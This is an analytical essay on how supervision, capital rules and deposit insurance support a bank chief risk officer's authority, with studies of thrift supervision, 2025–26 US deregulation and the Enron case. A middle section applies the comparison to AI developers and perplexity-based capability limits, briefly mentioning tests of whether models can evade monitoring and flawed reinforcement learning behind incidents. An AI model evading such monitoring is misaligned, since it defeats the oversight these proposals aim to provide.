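With $1 billion of loans, a 100% risk weight and a 10% capital requirement, the bank must fund $100 million of the loans with owners' money. It can borrow the other $900 million, mostly from depositors. The next table shows different risk weights, assuming that the owners want a return of 12% a year.

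| Risk weight | Owners' money behind $1 billion of loans | Annual profit needed for a 12% return |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 million | $2.4 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $6 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $12 million |
| 150% | $150 million | $18 million |

A CRO can use this unit to argue with people who disagree about the risk. At a 100% weight, the $3 billion of personal loans would tie up $300 million. The head of consumer lending will say that $90 million a year is a 30% return. The CRO can answer that the extra $240 million of losses in a recession would use up 80% of the capital behind the loans. If the CRO thinks the loans should have a weight of 150%, the bank can apply that weight internally, whatever the regulators require. The loans would then tie up $450 million and the return would fall to 20%.

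The calculation can also bring the CRO allies. At a 50% weight, the same $300 million could support $6 billion of mortgages, which gives the head of mortgage lending a reason to side with the CRO. But a 20% return may still be the bank's best use of the money, in which case the CRO loses the argument under the method the CRO proposed.

Binding capital rules are fairly recent. Until the 1980s, US agencies used capital ratios as guidelines. A bank that fell below them could expect attention from supervisors but hadn't broken a rule. The first binding regulation came in 1985 and was very simple, whereas Tarullo calls the current rules "almost mind-numbingly" detailed.

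### Premiums and corrective steps

Banks pay for deposit insurance, and a bank with poor ratings pays more. Suppose the invented bank pays 0.05% a year on its $120 billion of assets minus its $12 billion of capital, which comes to $54 million. If a bad rating doubled the rate, it would pay another $54 million a year, more than the $40 million it gains each year by overriding the CRO. But one disputed loan purchase would probably not change the rating. Without a downgrade, the purchase would add at most $1.5 million a year to the premium, which is 0.05% of $3 billion in new assets. The CRO can therefore use the premium to make a good argument about the bank's general conduct, but only a very weak one about these loans.

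Premiums can also stop reflecting risk for long periods. Most US banks paid nothing for deposit insurance between 1996 and 2006, because Congress had barred the FDIC from charging sound banks while its fund was large enough. In those years, a CRO could have argued that a plan would raise the premium only if the plan threatened the bank's status as sound.

Corrective steps are more predictable. After hundreds of savings institutions failed in the 1980s, Congress told the agencies to sort banks into categories by capital and to act when a bank fell to a lower category. Some steps are mandatory, and others are left to the agencies' discretion. The table uses total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets for the first four categories, though banks must meet other ratios too.

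| Category | Capital | Examples of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | No restrictions under this system |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% to 10% | The bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Senior executives can't get bonuses or raises without the agency's approval |
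| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The agency must normally put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

A CRO who can show that a plan would push the bank below one of these thresholds doesn't have to persuade an examiner that the plan is imprudent. Suppose the invented bank has $103 billion of risk-weighted assets after buying the loans. Its $12 billion of capital is 11.7% of that, and losing $240 million would reduce the ratio to 11.4%, with no legal consequence. If the bank had only $10.5 billion of capital and the same evidence about the borrowers, the same loss would reduce the ratio from 10.2% to just under 10%, and the CRO could tell the board which freedom the bank would lose.

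### How banks game measurable substitutes

Capital ratios are a proxy for a bank's risk of failure, and Tarullo writes that they remain an imperfect one despite decades of refinement. A bank can therefore improve its ratio without becoming safer.

The simplest way for a bank to exploit risk weights is to choose the riskiest assets that share a weight. If every business loan has a weight of 100%, a loan to a shaky company requires no more capital than a loan to a sound one, and it pays more interest. Banks have also restructured deals to fit categories that require less capital. Under the first international capital agreement, a promise to lend for up to a year needed no capital, so banks wrote promises lasting 364 days and renewed them.

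Securitization offered larger savings. It involves pooling loans and selling claims on the pool, some of which take losses before others. Before the 2007–2009 crisis, US rules gave many claims with top credit ratings a weight of only 20%. Suppose other investors agree to take the first $150 million of losses on the $3 billion of personal loans, and the invented bank buys a top-rated claim on the remaining $2.85 billion. Its capital requirement drops from $300 million to $57 million, a fall of 81%. If 12% of the pool goes bad, the bank loses $210 million instead of $360 million, a fall of 42%. The bank has less risk, but it holds much less capital for each dollar of that risk. Regulators later stopped relying on credit ratings and tied these weights more closely to how much loss other investors would take first.

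Regulators also use a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. At a 4% ratio, the claim would need $114 million of capital however safe it looked. A leverage ratio alone would encourage banks to buy riskier assets, so regulators combine it with the risk-weighted ratio, and each makes the other harder to game.

Even with capital rules and deposit insurance, someone has to examine the bank's actual business. Tarullo thinks a distinctive job of supervision is to find activities that undermine the limits on risk, whether or not the bank intends them to. A CRO does the same job from inside the bank, and often has to tell colleagues that a legal way to hold less capital hasn't reduced the risk. The three banks that failed in 2023 had apparently met their capital and other requirements for most of the preceding period, with one possible exception. At Silicon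 Valley Bank, a CRO who relied on the capital ratio would have had no reason to object to the bank's government-backed bonds. The bonds had low risk weights because the borrowers were very unlikely to default, but they lost value when interest rates rose.

### Liability insurance and reserves for AI developers

AI developers don't take insured deposits, so no public insurer has a reason to watch them. A law could give private insurers a reason by requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The United States has a similar requirement for nuclear power. Reactor operators must carry private liability insurance and contribute to a shared industry pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the law caps their total liability.

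Suppose a developer must carry $10 billion of insurance, which costs $100 million a year, and the insurer would charge $250 million if the developer released a model over its AI risk officer's objection. The officer could then tell the chief executive that overriding the objection would cost an extra $150 million a year. The insurer would probably also ask for test results, and it might hire people who understood them. Bank examiners give a CRO similar support, but without putting a price on overriding the CRO's objection.

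The insurer has no reason to care about losses above $10 billion. It also has few past claims on which to base a premium, so it may exclude the most serious harms from the policy. It pays only if a court or settlement makes the developer liable, and liability could be hard to establish if a criminal used the model to cause the harm. If the premium were flat, insurance would also give the developer less reason to be careful, as deposit insurance did for banks.

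Required reserves would work more like bank capital. Suppose that releasing a model three months early would earn a developer $2 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the early release would do society more harm than good. If the developer can lose at most $50 billion, its expected loss is only $500 million and it will want to go ahead. The early release would stop being profitable only if its owners had at least $200 billion at stake. A smaller reserve would still compensate some victims and make owners somewhat more willing to listen to the risk officer, but it would not reverse this decision.

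A reserve requirement would also need something like a risk weight. Bank regulators can base weights on decades of loan defaults. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models, so the requirement would have to depend on something measurable, such as a model's capability.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI has proposed a measure of capability, though as a basis for limits on development and not for reserves. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen:

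*loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)*

*perplexity = e^loss*

A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. It would be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. His main idea is that developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

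In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. An AI risk officer could cite such a limit in an argument, but it is undecided whether anyone outside the company would support the officer.

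Anthropic replied on December 4 in Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this objection, using scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

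| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. It could also have weakened a risk officer's objection to o3, because colleagues could have answered that the model was within the agreed limit. Banks have the same problem when managers treat a sufficient capital ratio as proof that a plan is safe.

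According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan also argues that a developer could game the measure with almost no effort by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. Gaming a capital rule usually takes more effort because a bank has to change its assets or contracts.

Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses are 0.92 and 0.71, and the second looks close to the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing by words would give both models 1.2. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments aren't difficult,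 which is probably true. But each company also tests on its own data, so the companies would have to agree on a common text and keep it out of training.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes the related concern that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods.

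These are strong objections to a limit based only on perplexity, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements". Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) sensibly argues that perplexity misses at least half of what makes a model capable, but that each company's trend is informative even when nobody can compare levels between companies. By this measure, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved sharply. A risk officer could cite a sharp improvement as a reason to run more tests before release.

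Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how the company divides its computing power. Bank regulators similarly use more than one measure, with two capital ratios, and employ examiners to check the figures. Kaplan wants outside auditors inside AI companies to do the same checking.

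A CRO can compare a $240 million loss with $300 million of capital, but a capability score doesn't give an AI risk officer a unit like the dollar. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for putting many tests on a single scale, even when models have taken different tests. But an Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the Epoch index to IQ, where modeling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. A rise from 130 to 140 need not add as much capability as a rise from 140 to 150. The score also doesn't measure how much harm a model could do, so an AI risk officer with a score of 149 has to argue separately about what the model might do and how bad that would be.

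### Where the comparison fails

Bank capital works because a bank's losses are mostly financial. If borrowers default, shareholders lose money, depositors get their money back, and the bank may carry on. No reserve can undo an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help, and after a large enough disaster there may be no functioning courts to award compensation or insurers to pay it. Financial requirements can make owners more cautious and fund compensation for moderate harms, but for the worst harms an AI risk officer needs the power to delay or stop a release.

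Deposit insurance also gives the state a claim on banks that it doesn't have on AI developers. The FDIC must repay insured depositors if a bank fails, so it can charge banks premiums and has an obvious reason to inspect them. A government would pay much of the cost of an AI disaster through its health services, police and emergency aid, but it collects no premiums from AI developers in advance and has no insurance to withdraw from a reckless one. Legislators who want similar powers over AI developers would have to justify them by the harm that developers could do to other people, which is the part of the case for bank regulation that doesn't depend on deposits.

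## Testing the claim against studies of stronger and weaker supervision

Economists have studied supervision by looking for occasions when some banks got more or less of it for reasons unrelated to their riskiness. Simply comparing existing banks doesn't work, because examiners spend the most time on banks that worry them, so heavily supervised banks would often look riskier than the rest. The cleanest test of what supervisors do for a CRO would be to send examiners to a random set of banks, leave the others alone, and see which risk officers kept winning arguments, but no government is likely to allow that.

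### Two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts

The most striking case comes from the early 1980s, when regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home mortgages. The regional bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983, only months after officials in Washington approved the move. It offered its employees little help with relocating, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned, including the division's chief. Only two field supervisors stayed. They split the region, which left each with almost 250 thrifts, compared with a normal load of no more than three a few years later.

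Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment, an event that sorts similar firms into groups roughly at random. The main argument for Dallas was its airport, not the condition of the region's thrifts. They also compared only federally chartered thrifts, which followed nearly identical rules across the country. A difference that appeared after the move should therefore come from supervision rather than regulation.

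Their method is called difference in differences:

*effect = change at thrifts in the region − change at thrifts elsewhere*

Suppose risky loans rise from 12% to 18% of assets in the region and from 10% to 11% elsewhere. The estimated effect of losing supervisors is then 6 − 1 = 5 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the office had stayed in Little Rock, which is plausible here because their risky lending had moved in parallel the year before.

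The economists counted three kinds of investment as risky: loans on commercial property, loans for buying and developing land, and stakes in subsidiaries that could enter businesses closed to the thrifts themselves. Congress had only recently let thrifts expand into these areas, and most managers had little experience with them.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of losing supervisors |
|---|---|
| Risky real estate investments | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets on average, and over 7 points by the end of 1985 |
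| Total assets | 15% to 21% faster growth |
| Reported capital ratio | Up 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Core capital ratio, without accounting devices | Down about 1 percentage point |
| Odds of failure | Up 30%, or roughly 24 extra failures |

Seven percentage points is a lot for thrifts, whose capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets by the middle of the decade. A thrift that lost a fifth of those extra investments would lose 1.4% of its assets, or 40% of its capital. The economists estimated that the extra failures cost the thrifts' deposit insurer about $5.4 billion. The capital figures are another example of gaming, since anyone who looked only at the reported ratio would have concluded that these thrifts were getting safer.

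Kandrac and Schlusche also found the effect when they compared Arkansas with neighboring Missouri, two states with little oil, so it is unlikely to be explained by the falling price of oil, on which Texas and Louisiana depended. Similar commercial banks in the region, which shared the local economy but had other supervisors, showed no effect. The timing of the recovery is also persuasive. In early 1986, the other regional banks agreed to send 250 people for a six-week inspection of the region's thrifts, and the increase in risk stopped when they arrived. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) reached the same main conclusions in the peer-reviewed version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*.

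This is strong evidence that supervision restrains banks. If owners' fear of losing their own money could replace supervisors, thrifts with more capital should have changed less after the move, but they changed just as much as the others. That favors the strong form of the claim about CROs, but only a little, because even the owners of the better-capitalized thrifts had small stakes by modern standards. The invented bank's shareholders have 10% of its assets at risk and might be more careful.

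### More attention and tougher examiners

Few banks lose nearly all their supervisors, so it also helps to study smaller differences in supervision. The Federal Reserve divides the country into districts, and the largest banks in each district get more of its supervisors' time than their size and risk would explain. A $40 billion bank might be the largest in one district and the eighth largest in another. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks had less risky loan portfolios, had less volatile results and were less affected by industry downturns, but they didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

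A CRO can use the finding about profit to answer colleagues, who usually say that caution costs money. The banks under closer supervision were more cautious, with no visible loss of profit. But the finding is an average, so the CRO can't use it to settle a dispute about one loan purchase. The invented bank would still give up $40 million a year if the CRO turned out to be wrong.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, compares how strict state and federal examiners are with the same banks. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule set in advance by law, so the examiners change while the bank, its managers and its rules stay the same. Federal examiners downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Kandrac and Schlusche cite the paper as also finding that banks with a lenient supervisor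 put off corrective action until a stricter one arrives. If that is right, a CRO at one of these banks should find colleagues easier to persuade in the months before a federal examination.

### From a bank's risk to its CRO's authority

None of these three studies measured whether anyone listened to a risk officer. The thrifts of 1983 didn't have CROs in the modern sense. Supervisors might have restrained the thrifts in several ways, most of which don't involve a risk officer's authority.

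Suppose the invented bank buys $1.5 billion of personal loans instead of $3 billion. The CRO may have persuaded the chief executive, with or without mentioning the OCC. Examiners may have complained to the chief executive directly, in which case the CRO's opinion made no difference. Or the head of consumer lending may have expected objections and asked for less. The bank's accounts would look the same in each case. Supervisors could even reduce a bank's risk while weakening its CRO, if directors decided that examiners were already doing the CRO's job and cut the risk department's budget.

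Ellul and Yerramilli measured the officer's position more directly in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), which scored US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk functions, using measures such as the CRO's rank and pay relative to the chief executive's. The scores already differed before 2008, although the Federal Reserve supervised all of these companies, and companies with higher scores had fewer bad loans and better results during the crisis. Banks whose boards disliked risk may have both hired strong officers and made safer loans, so the officers may not explain all of the difference.

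The differences in score matter more for the claim about independence than the results in the crisis do. Companies with the same supervisor gave their risk officers different amounts of authority, so some of that authority must have come from elsewhere, most likely from boards and chief executives. This doesn't refute the strong form of the claim, because supervision might still be necessary for risk officers to have any authority at these companies.

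Pay and rank are also imperfect measures of authority. A well-paid CRO with a seat on the executive committee may still lose every important argument. The rotation of state and federal examiners would allow a better test. Of the plans one CRO opposed over ten years, a researcher could compare how many the bank changed or dropped before federal examinations and before state ones. The CRO and most of the directors would be the same in both cases. If the CRO won 60% of disputes before federal examinations and 55% before state ones, tougher supervision would be adding little. If the figures were 60% and 20%, the CRO's authority would depend heavily on which examiners were coming. This test would still compare only strict and lenient supervision, so it couldn't show what happens with none.

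### Supervision that fails

A bank can be formally supervised without being supervised effectively. Tarullo argues that supervision is prone to occasional serious failures, even when agency leaders want it to be tough. Outsiders can't see how risky a bank's loans are, and an examiner's superiors have similar difficulty judging the examiner, because a team that reports few problems may have examined a sound bank or may have missed something. Congress can't easily judge the agencies' leaders either. Tarullo's leading example is Silicon Valley Bank, where weaknesses in supervision lasted several years under agency leaders appointed by presidents of both parties.

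Tarullo warns against reading too much into a few cases, and he accepts that some banks will fail even under capable supervisors. But he thinks the causes he identifies are structural, so better leaders wouldn't remove them. He suggests that examiners' use of AI may eventually be the best remedy.

If he is right, a CRO can lose official support without any change in the law or any announcement. The CRO might find out only when examiners read an objection and do nothing about it. This is consistent with both forms of the claim, but it complicates the research, because a study will tend to underestimate what effective supervisors do if some of its supervised banks had ineffective ones.

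Periodic failures of supervision also give boards a practical reason to protect the CRO themselves, whichever form of the claim is true. A rule that only the risk committee can dismiss the CRO may be the CRO's only protection in years when examiners aren't alert, and it adds almost no burden in other years.

### The American retreat of 2025 and 2026

US agencies are now deliberately reducing supervision, and an earlier round of deregulation gives some idea of what to expect. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) followed 91 bank holding companies from 2015 to early 2020, before and after a 2018 law relieved some of them of certain requirements. Large companies that benefited took more risk, earned more and spent less on compliance. The law changed rules as well as supervision, so this study, unlike the thrift study, can't separate their effects. But higher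 profits make it harder for a CRO to persuade colleagues, because those who ignored a warning can point to several good years.

Of the three main changes now under way, only one is final.

| Change | Status in early December 2026 | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower grounds for supervisory findings | Final, and in force since November 2 | All banks that the OCC or FDIC supervises |
| OCC guidelines only for banks with $700 billion or more | Still a proposal as of November 13 | 30 of the 38 banks now covered |
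| 30% cut in the Federal Reserve's supervision division | Planned for completion by the end of 2026 | Holding companies and state-chartered banks under the Federal Reserve |

In May the OCC also proposed revisions to the system for rating banks, and in August it proposed a separate rule on MRAs for violations of law. Either could change how much an examiner's criticism affects a bank.

**Narrower findings.** The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) cites the bank failures of March 2023 as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. That is a fair reading of what went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank. Opponents of the rule pointed instead to 2008, when banks' products and practices changed faster than regulations could, and wanted examiners to remain free to object early. Some also argued that poor policies and procedures are a sign of financial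 trouble to come, but the agencies said this did not match their experience.

The objection most relevant to a CRO's work was that banks might improve their financial results at the expense of their controls. The OCC and FDIC answered that they expect banks to operate prudently and that supervisors would address any material financial risk. When weak controls don't yet threaten a material loss, this answer relies on the bank's own restraint. That is reassuring if the weak form of the claim is true, but much less so if the strong form is.

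The OCC's guidelines on heightened standards protect a large national bank's CRO from dismissal by the chief executive. According to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026), the proposal to raise the threshold would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight. Because some of these banks share an owner, the number of covered banking organizations would fall from 31 to five, according to an OCC count cited by Sullivan & Cromwell.

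The OCC's main reason is that the guidelines are too detailed for most of the banks they cover. It thinks their "extreme prescriptiveness" is justified only for the largest and most complex banks (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). The other banks could design arrangements that suit them. The OCC could still apply the guidelines to a smaller bank that it considered highly complex or unusually risky, but it says this would be for extraordinary circumstances. It has also asked for ideas on making the guidelines less prescriptive, so the CROs of the eight remaining banks could be affected too.

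Detailed rules are a burden when they tell a bank how to arrange every committee, but they are useful to a CRO in a dispute. A rule that requires the board to approve the CRO's dismissal leaves little to argue about. A bank that designs its own arrangements could keep that rule or replace it with a vaguer promise that the CRO will have "appropriate stature".

The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade association for small banks, objected to the size of the increase. Its *Letter to the OCC Regarding Its Proposal to Modify the Threshold* (2026) supports reducing unnecessary burden but argues that $700 billion "goes far beyond what is appropriate or safe" given recent experience. It proposes a $100 billion threshold, which would keep the $120 billion bank under the guidelines. ICBA's members are far too small to be covered at any of these thresholds, so a higher one would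 benefit only their larger competitors.

The bank failures of 2023 only partly support ICBA. Silicon Valley Bank was less than a third the size of the proposed threshold, so banks well below it can cause serious trouble. But neither it nor the other two banks that failed that spring were national banks, so the OCC's guidelines didn't apply to them. Their failures therefore aren't evidence about whether the guidelines work.

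In October 2025, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a cut that would reduce the supervision division's authorized headcount from nearly 500 to about 350, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Banking Dive reports that the cut was part of a plan to shrink the whole Federal Reserve workforce by 10%, and that she hoped to make it mainly through retirements and voluntary departures. Bowman thinks bank regulation has become too complicated and imposes unnecessary costs on banks and their customers, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve to Cut Staff and Management Layers at Supervision Division*.

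Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who held Bowman's post before her, said the cut would make it harder for supervisors to act quickly and forcefully. He warned that the present capacity took nearly a decade to build, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025).

The thrift study supports Barr's general point, but the Federal Reserve's cut is much smaller than the one in 1983. The Little Rock office lost 77% of its supervision division almost at once and was left with two people in the field. The Federal Reserve is cutting 30% of a division in Washington over more than a year, and most of the examiners who visit banks work for its regional Reserve Banks. Having fewer people in Washington may slow decisions about penalties and approvals, but the CRO of a large holding company should still see the same examination team.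 Studies also differ on how much the number of examiners matters. Kandrac and Schlusche note that Agarwal and colleagues found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient they were.

### What to expect for risk officers

The two forms of the claim lead to different forecasts if the OCC adopts its threshold. Suppose CROs at all 38 banks now get their banks to change or drop 60 of every 100 plans they oppose. The figures below are invented to show the pattern each form predicts two or three years after adoption.

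| Banks | If the strong form is right | If the weak form is right |
|---|---|---|
| Still under the guidelines | 55 | 55 |
| Released, but the board keeps control of the CRO's pay and dismissal | 35 | 52 |
| Released, and the board gives up that control | 35 | 40 |

Even the banks still under the guidelines lose a little, because the narrower grounds for findings also apply to them. The middle row distinguishes the two forms because it shows how well a board's written protections work once the OCC stops checking them.

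Real figures would be harder to interpret. Boards choose whether to keep the protections, and the ones that do probably already respected their CROs. A researcher should therefore compare how much each group changed rather than which group ends up higher. The eight banks that remain covered are also a poor comparison group because they are much larger than the others. A recession could also improve every CRO's standing, since people listen to warnings about loan losses when loans are going bad.

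Outsiders won't see most of the evidence, because banks don't publish their overrides and examiners can't disclose them. A CRO's departure, a new reporting line or a cut in pay is sometimes public, and journalists could usefully look into a departure soon after a risky expansion. Economists at the agencies could learn more. Hirtle and colleagues used confidential records of how supervisors spend their time, and agency staff could study risk committee minutes in the same way. They would need to follow banks for some time, because the thrifts took about two years to build up their extra risk even after losing nearly all their supervisors.

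The rule on findings allows another comparison that doesn't have to wait for the OCC's threshold. Suppose that in 2027 the invented bank's CRO objects to the technology company's loans because losses could triple in a recession and because the company checks borrowers' identities carelessly. The first objection could still lead to an MRA, but the second would probably lead only to a supervisory observation.

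If CROs depend on supervisors as much as the strong form implies, they should keep winning arguments about credit losses but start losing arguments about controls. The weak form predicts a smaller gap, especially at banks whose directors care about controls for their own reasons. The same officer raises both kinds of objection with the same board in the same economy, which removes most of the problems with comparing banks. The main remaining difficulty is that a sensible CRO will start presenting weak identity checks as an estimated dollar loss from fraud, so a researcher would have to classify each objection by the underlying weakness rather than its wording.

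## Testing the claim at firms without compulsory supervision: Enron and Lehman Brothers

Every firm in those studies had a supervisor with legal power over it, even the thrifts that rarely saw one. Enron, an energy trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001, had no prudential supervisor. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, had a supervisor for the whole firm only because it had volunteered for one. Both firms had a chief risk officer, and investigators later examined both firms' files.

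### Enron's risk officer could refuse to sign

Enron traded contracts to deliver gas and electricity, and its risks resembled a bank's. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, notes that Enron ran this business outside the controls on investment companies and commodity brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) policed what Enron told investors, but no agency examined whether its trades were sensible.

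Enron's CRO, Rick Buy, ran a department called Risk Assessment and Control. John Duncan, a director since Enron began, told a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2002 that the board had created the risk officer's post and staffed the department with nearly 100 people. He said they were supposed to report the most serious concerns to the board. Staff summarized large deals on approval sheets. The board's Finance Committee reviewed deals above $25 million and had to approve any of $75 million or more.

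In October 1999 Buy got a power that few bank CROs have. On paper, he could stop any sale of Enron's assets to LJM2, a private fund, by refusing to sign. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, wanted to run the fund, which would put him on both sides of each sale. Management proposed that the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, approve every deal. Herbert Winokur, who chaired the Finance Committee, testified that the committee added Buy's approval as a second requirement.

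*Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reprints part of the report by the board's investigating committee, known as the Powers report after its chairman. This report and the Senate report together show what happened to the controls.

| Control on LJM deals | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Buy approves | He looked mainly at the risk to Enron, and some deals never reached him |
| Causey approves | He mainly checked that the right business staff had signed |
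| Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, approves (from 2000) | His signature is missing from many sheets, and he said he would sign if Buy and Causey had |
| Audit Committee reviews the deals each year | It spent at most 30 minutes on a list of deals and never asked for an approval sheet |

Each person relied on someone else to ask whether the deals were fair to Enron. The approval form came with its boxes already checked, and some deals closed before anyone had completed it. When Enron sold LJM2 an asset it had recently bought, Buy's staff compared the sale price with what Enron had paid. The Powers report identifies this as the only point where anyone examined the substance of a deal. But the main problem was that many of the deals moved losses off Enron's accounts without moving the risk to anyone else.

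Buy signed off on these deals, so management didn't need to override him. A researcher who counted overrides would have found no sign that he disagreed with his colleagues.

He also had access to the board and didn't use it when it mattered. Enron had set up vehicles called Raptors to absorb losses on its investments, and backed them with its own shares. By February 2001, two of them owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay. Buy and Causey received a daily report showing this, but apparently neither told the board committees that met that month. By March the gap was about $500 million.

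Duncan blamed this silence for the board's failure to act. He testified that Enron might have been saved if just one officer or employee had told a director the truth. The Senate subcommittee disagreed. It found that much of what was wrong had never been hidden from the directors. In February 1999 Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, told the Audit Committee that some of the company's accounting practices pushed the limits of what was acceptable. No director objected or asked for a second opinion. A warning from Buy therefore probably wouldn't have achieved much, though that doesn't excuse his silence.

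A bank examiner would have been entitled to read the daily report on the Raptors. Andersen, Enron's outside auditor, also had access to the files, and 14 of its partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about Fastow's conflict of interest, decided to keep Enron, and raised none of this with the Audit Committee a week later. Enron had paid Andersen more than $50 million the year before. Andersen had little independence despite being outside the company, because Enron could dismiss it.

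### What happened to people who objected

Vincent Kaminski's group of analysts in Buy's department advised against the first LJM deal in 1999. Enron owned shares in an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections, that had risen in value from $10 million to about $300 million. Fastow's first fund, LJM1, was meant to protect Enron against a fall in the share price, but Enron's own stock backed the fund's promise to pay, so the protection could fail if both stocks fell together. The board approved the deal on June 28, in a one-hour meeting that also covered a stock split and a new corporate jet.

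In mid-July Skilling telephoned Kaminski and, according to trial testimony on the Famous Trials website, told him that his group was moving from the risk department to the trading business because of complaints that it "acted more like cops" than people who help deals along. Kaminski looked for what had caused the complaints and could identify only the group's work on the LJM deal. The move put the analysts under the people whose risks they had been judging, an arrangement that the OCC's guidelines forbid at large national banks.

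Jeff McMahon, Enron's treasurer, complained to Skilling in March 2000 that he had to negotiate against his own boss, Fastow. His notes for the meeting include the line "Bonuses do get affected". McMahon believed that Enron had penalized him for resisting LJM and rewarded a colleague who cooperated. Skilling remembered the conversation as only about pay. McMahon soon accepted a transfer, and his successor helped design the first Raptor.

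Enron's system of staff reviews gave dealmakers another way to retaliate. Time's *Rank and Fire* describes sessions in which as many as 25 managers ranked employees together, and anyone in the company could submit a review of anyone else. Traders could therefore review an analyst who had held up their deals. Even if nobody abused the system, an analyst who expected to need those managers' goodwill at the next ranking would be careful about which deals to challenge.

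The closest thing to a record of how often Enron's risk group stopped a deal is an anonymous comment in a staff survey, *Lay It on the Line* (2001). The employee wrote that in 1998 and part of 2000 the group could not turn deals down and didn't get enough time to review them, although executives presented it to Wall Street as a separate and powerful control. This is the opinion of one possibly disgruntled employee, but Enron compiled the comments three months before it went bankrupt, so hindsight doesn't explain it. The employee proposed sending the group's refusals to a broad management committee instead of the chairman's office.

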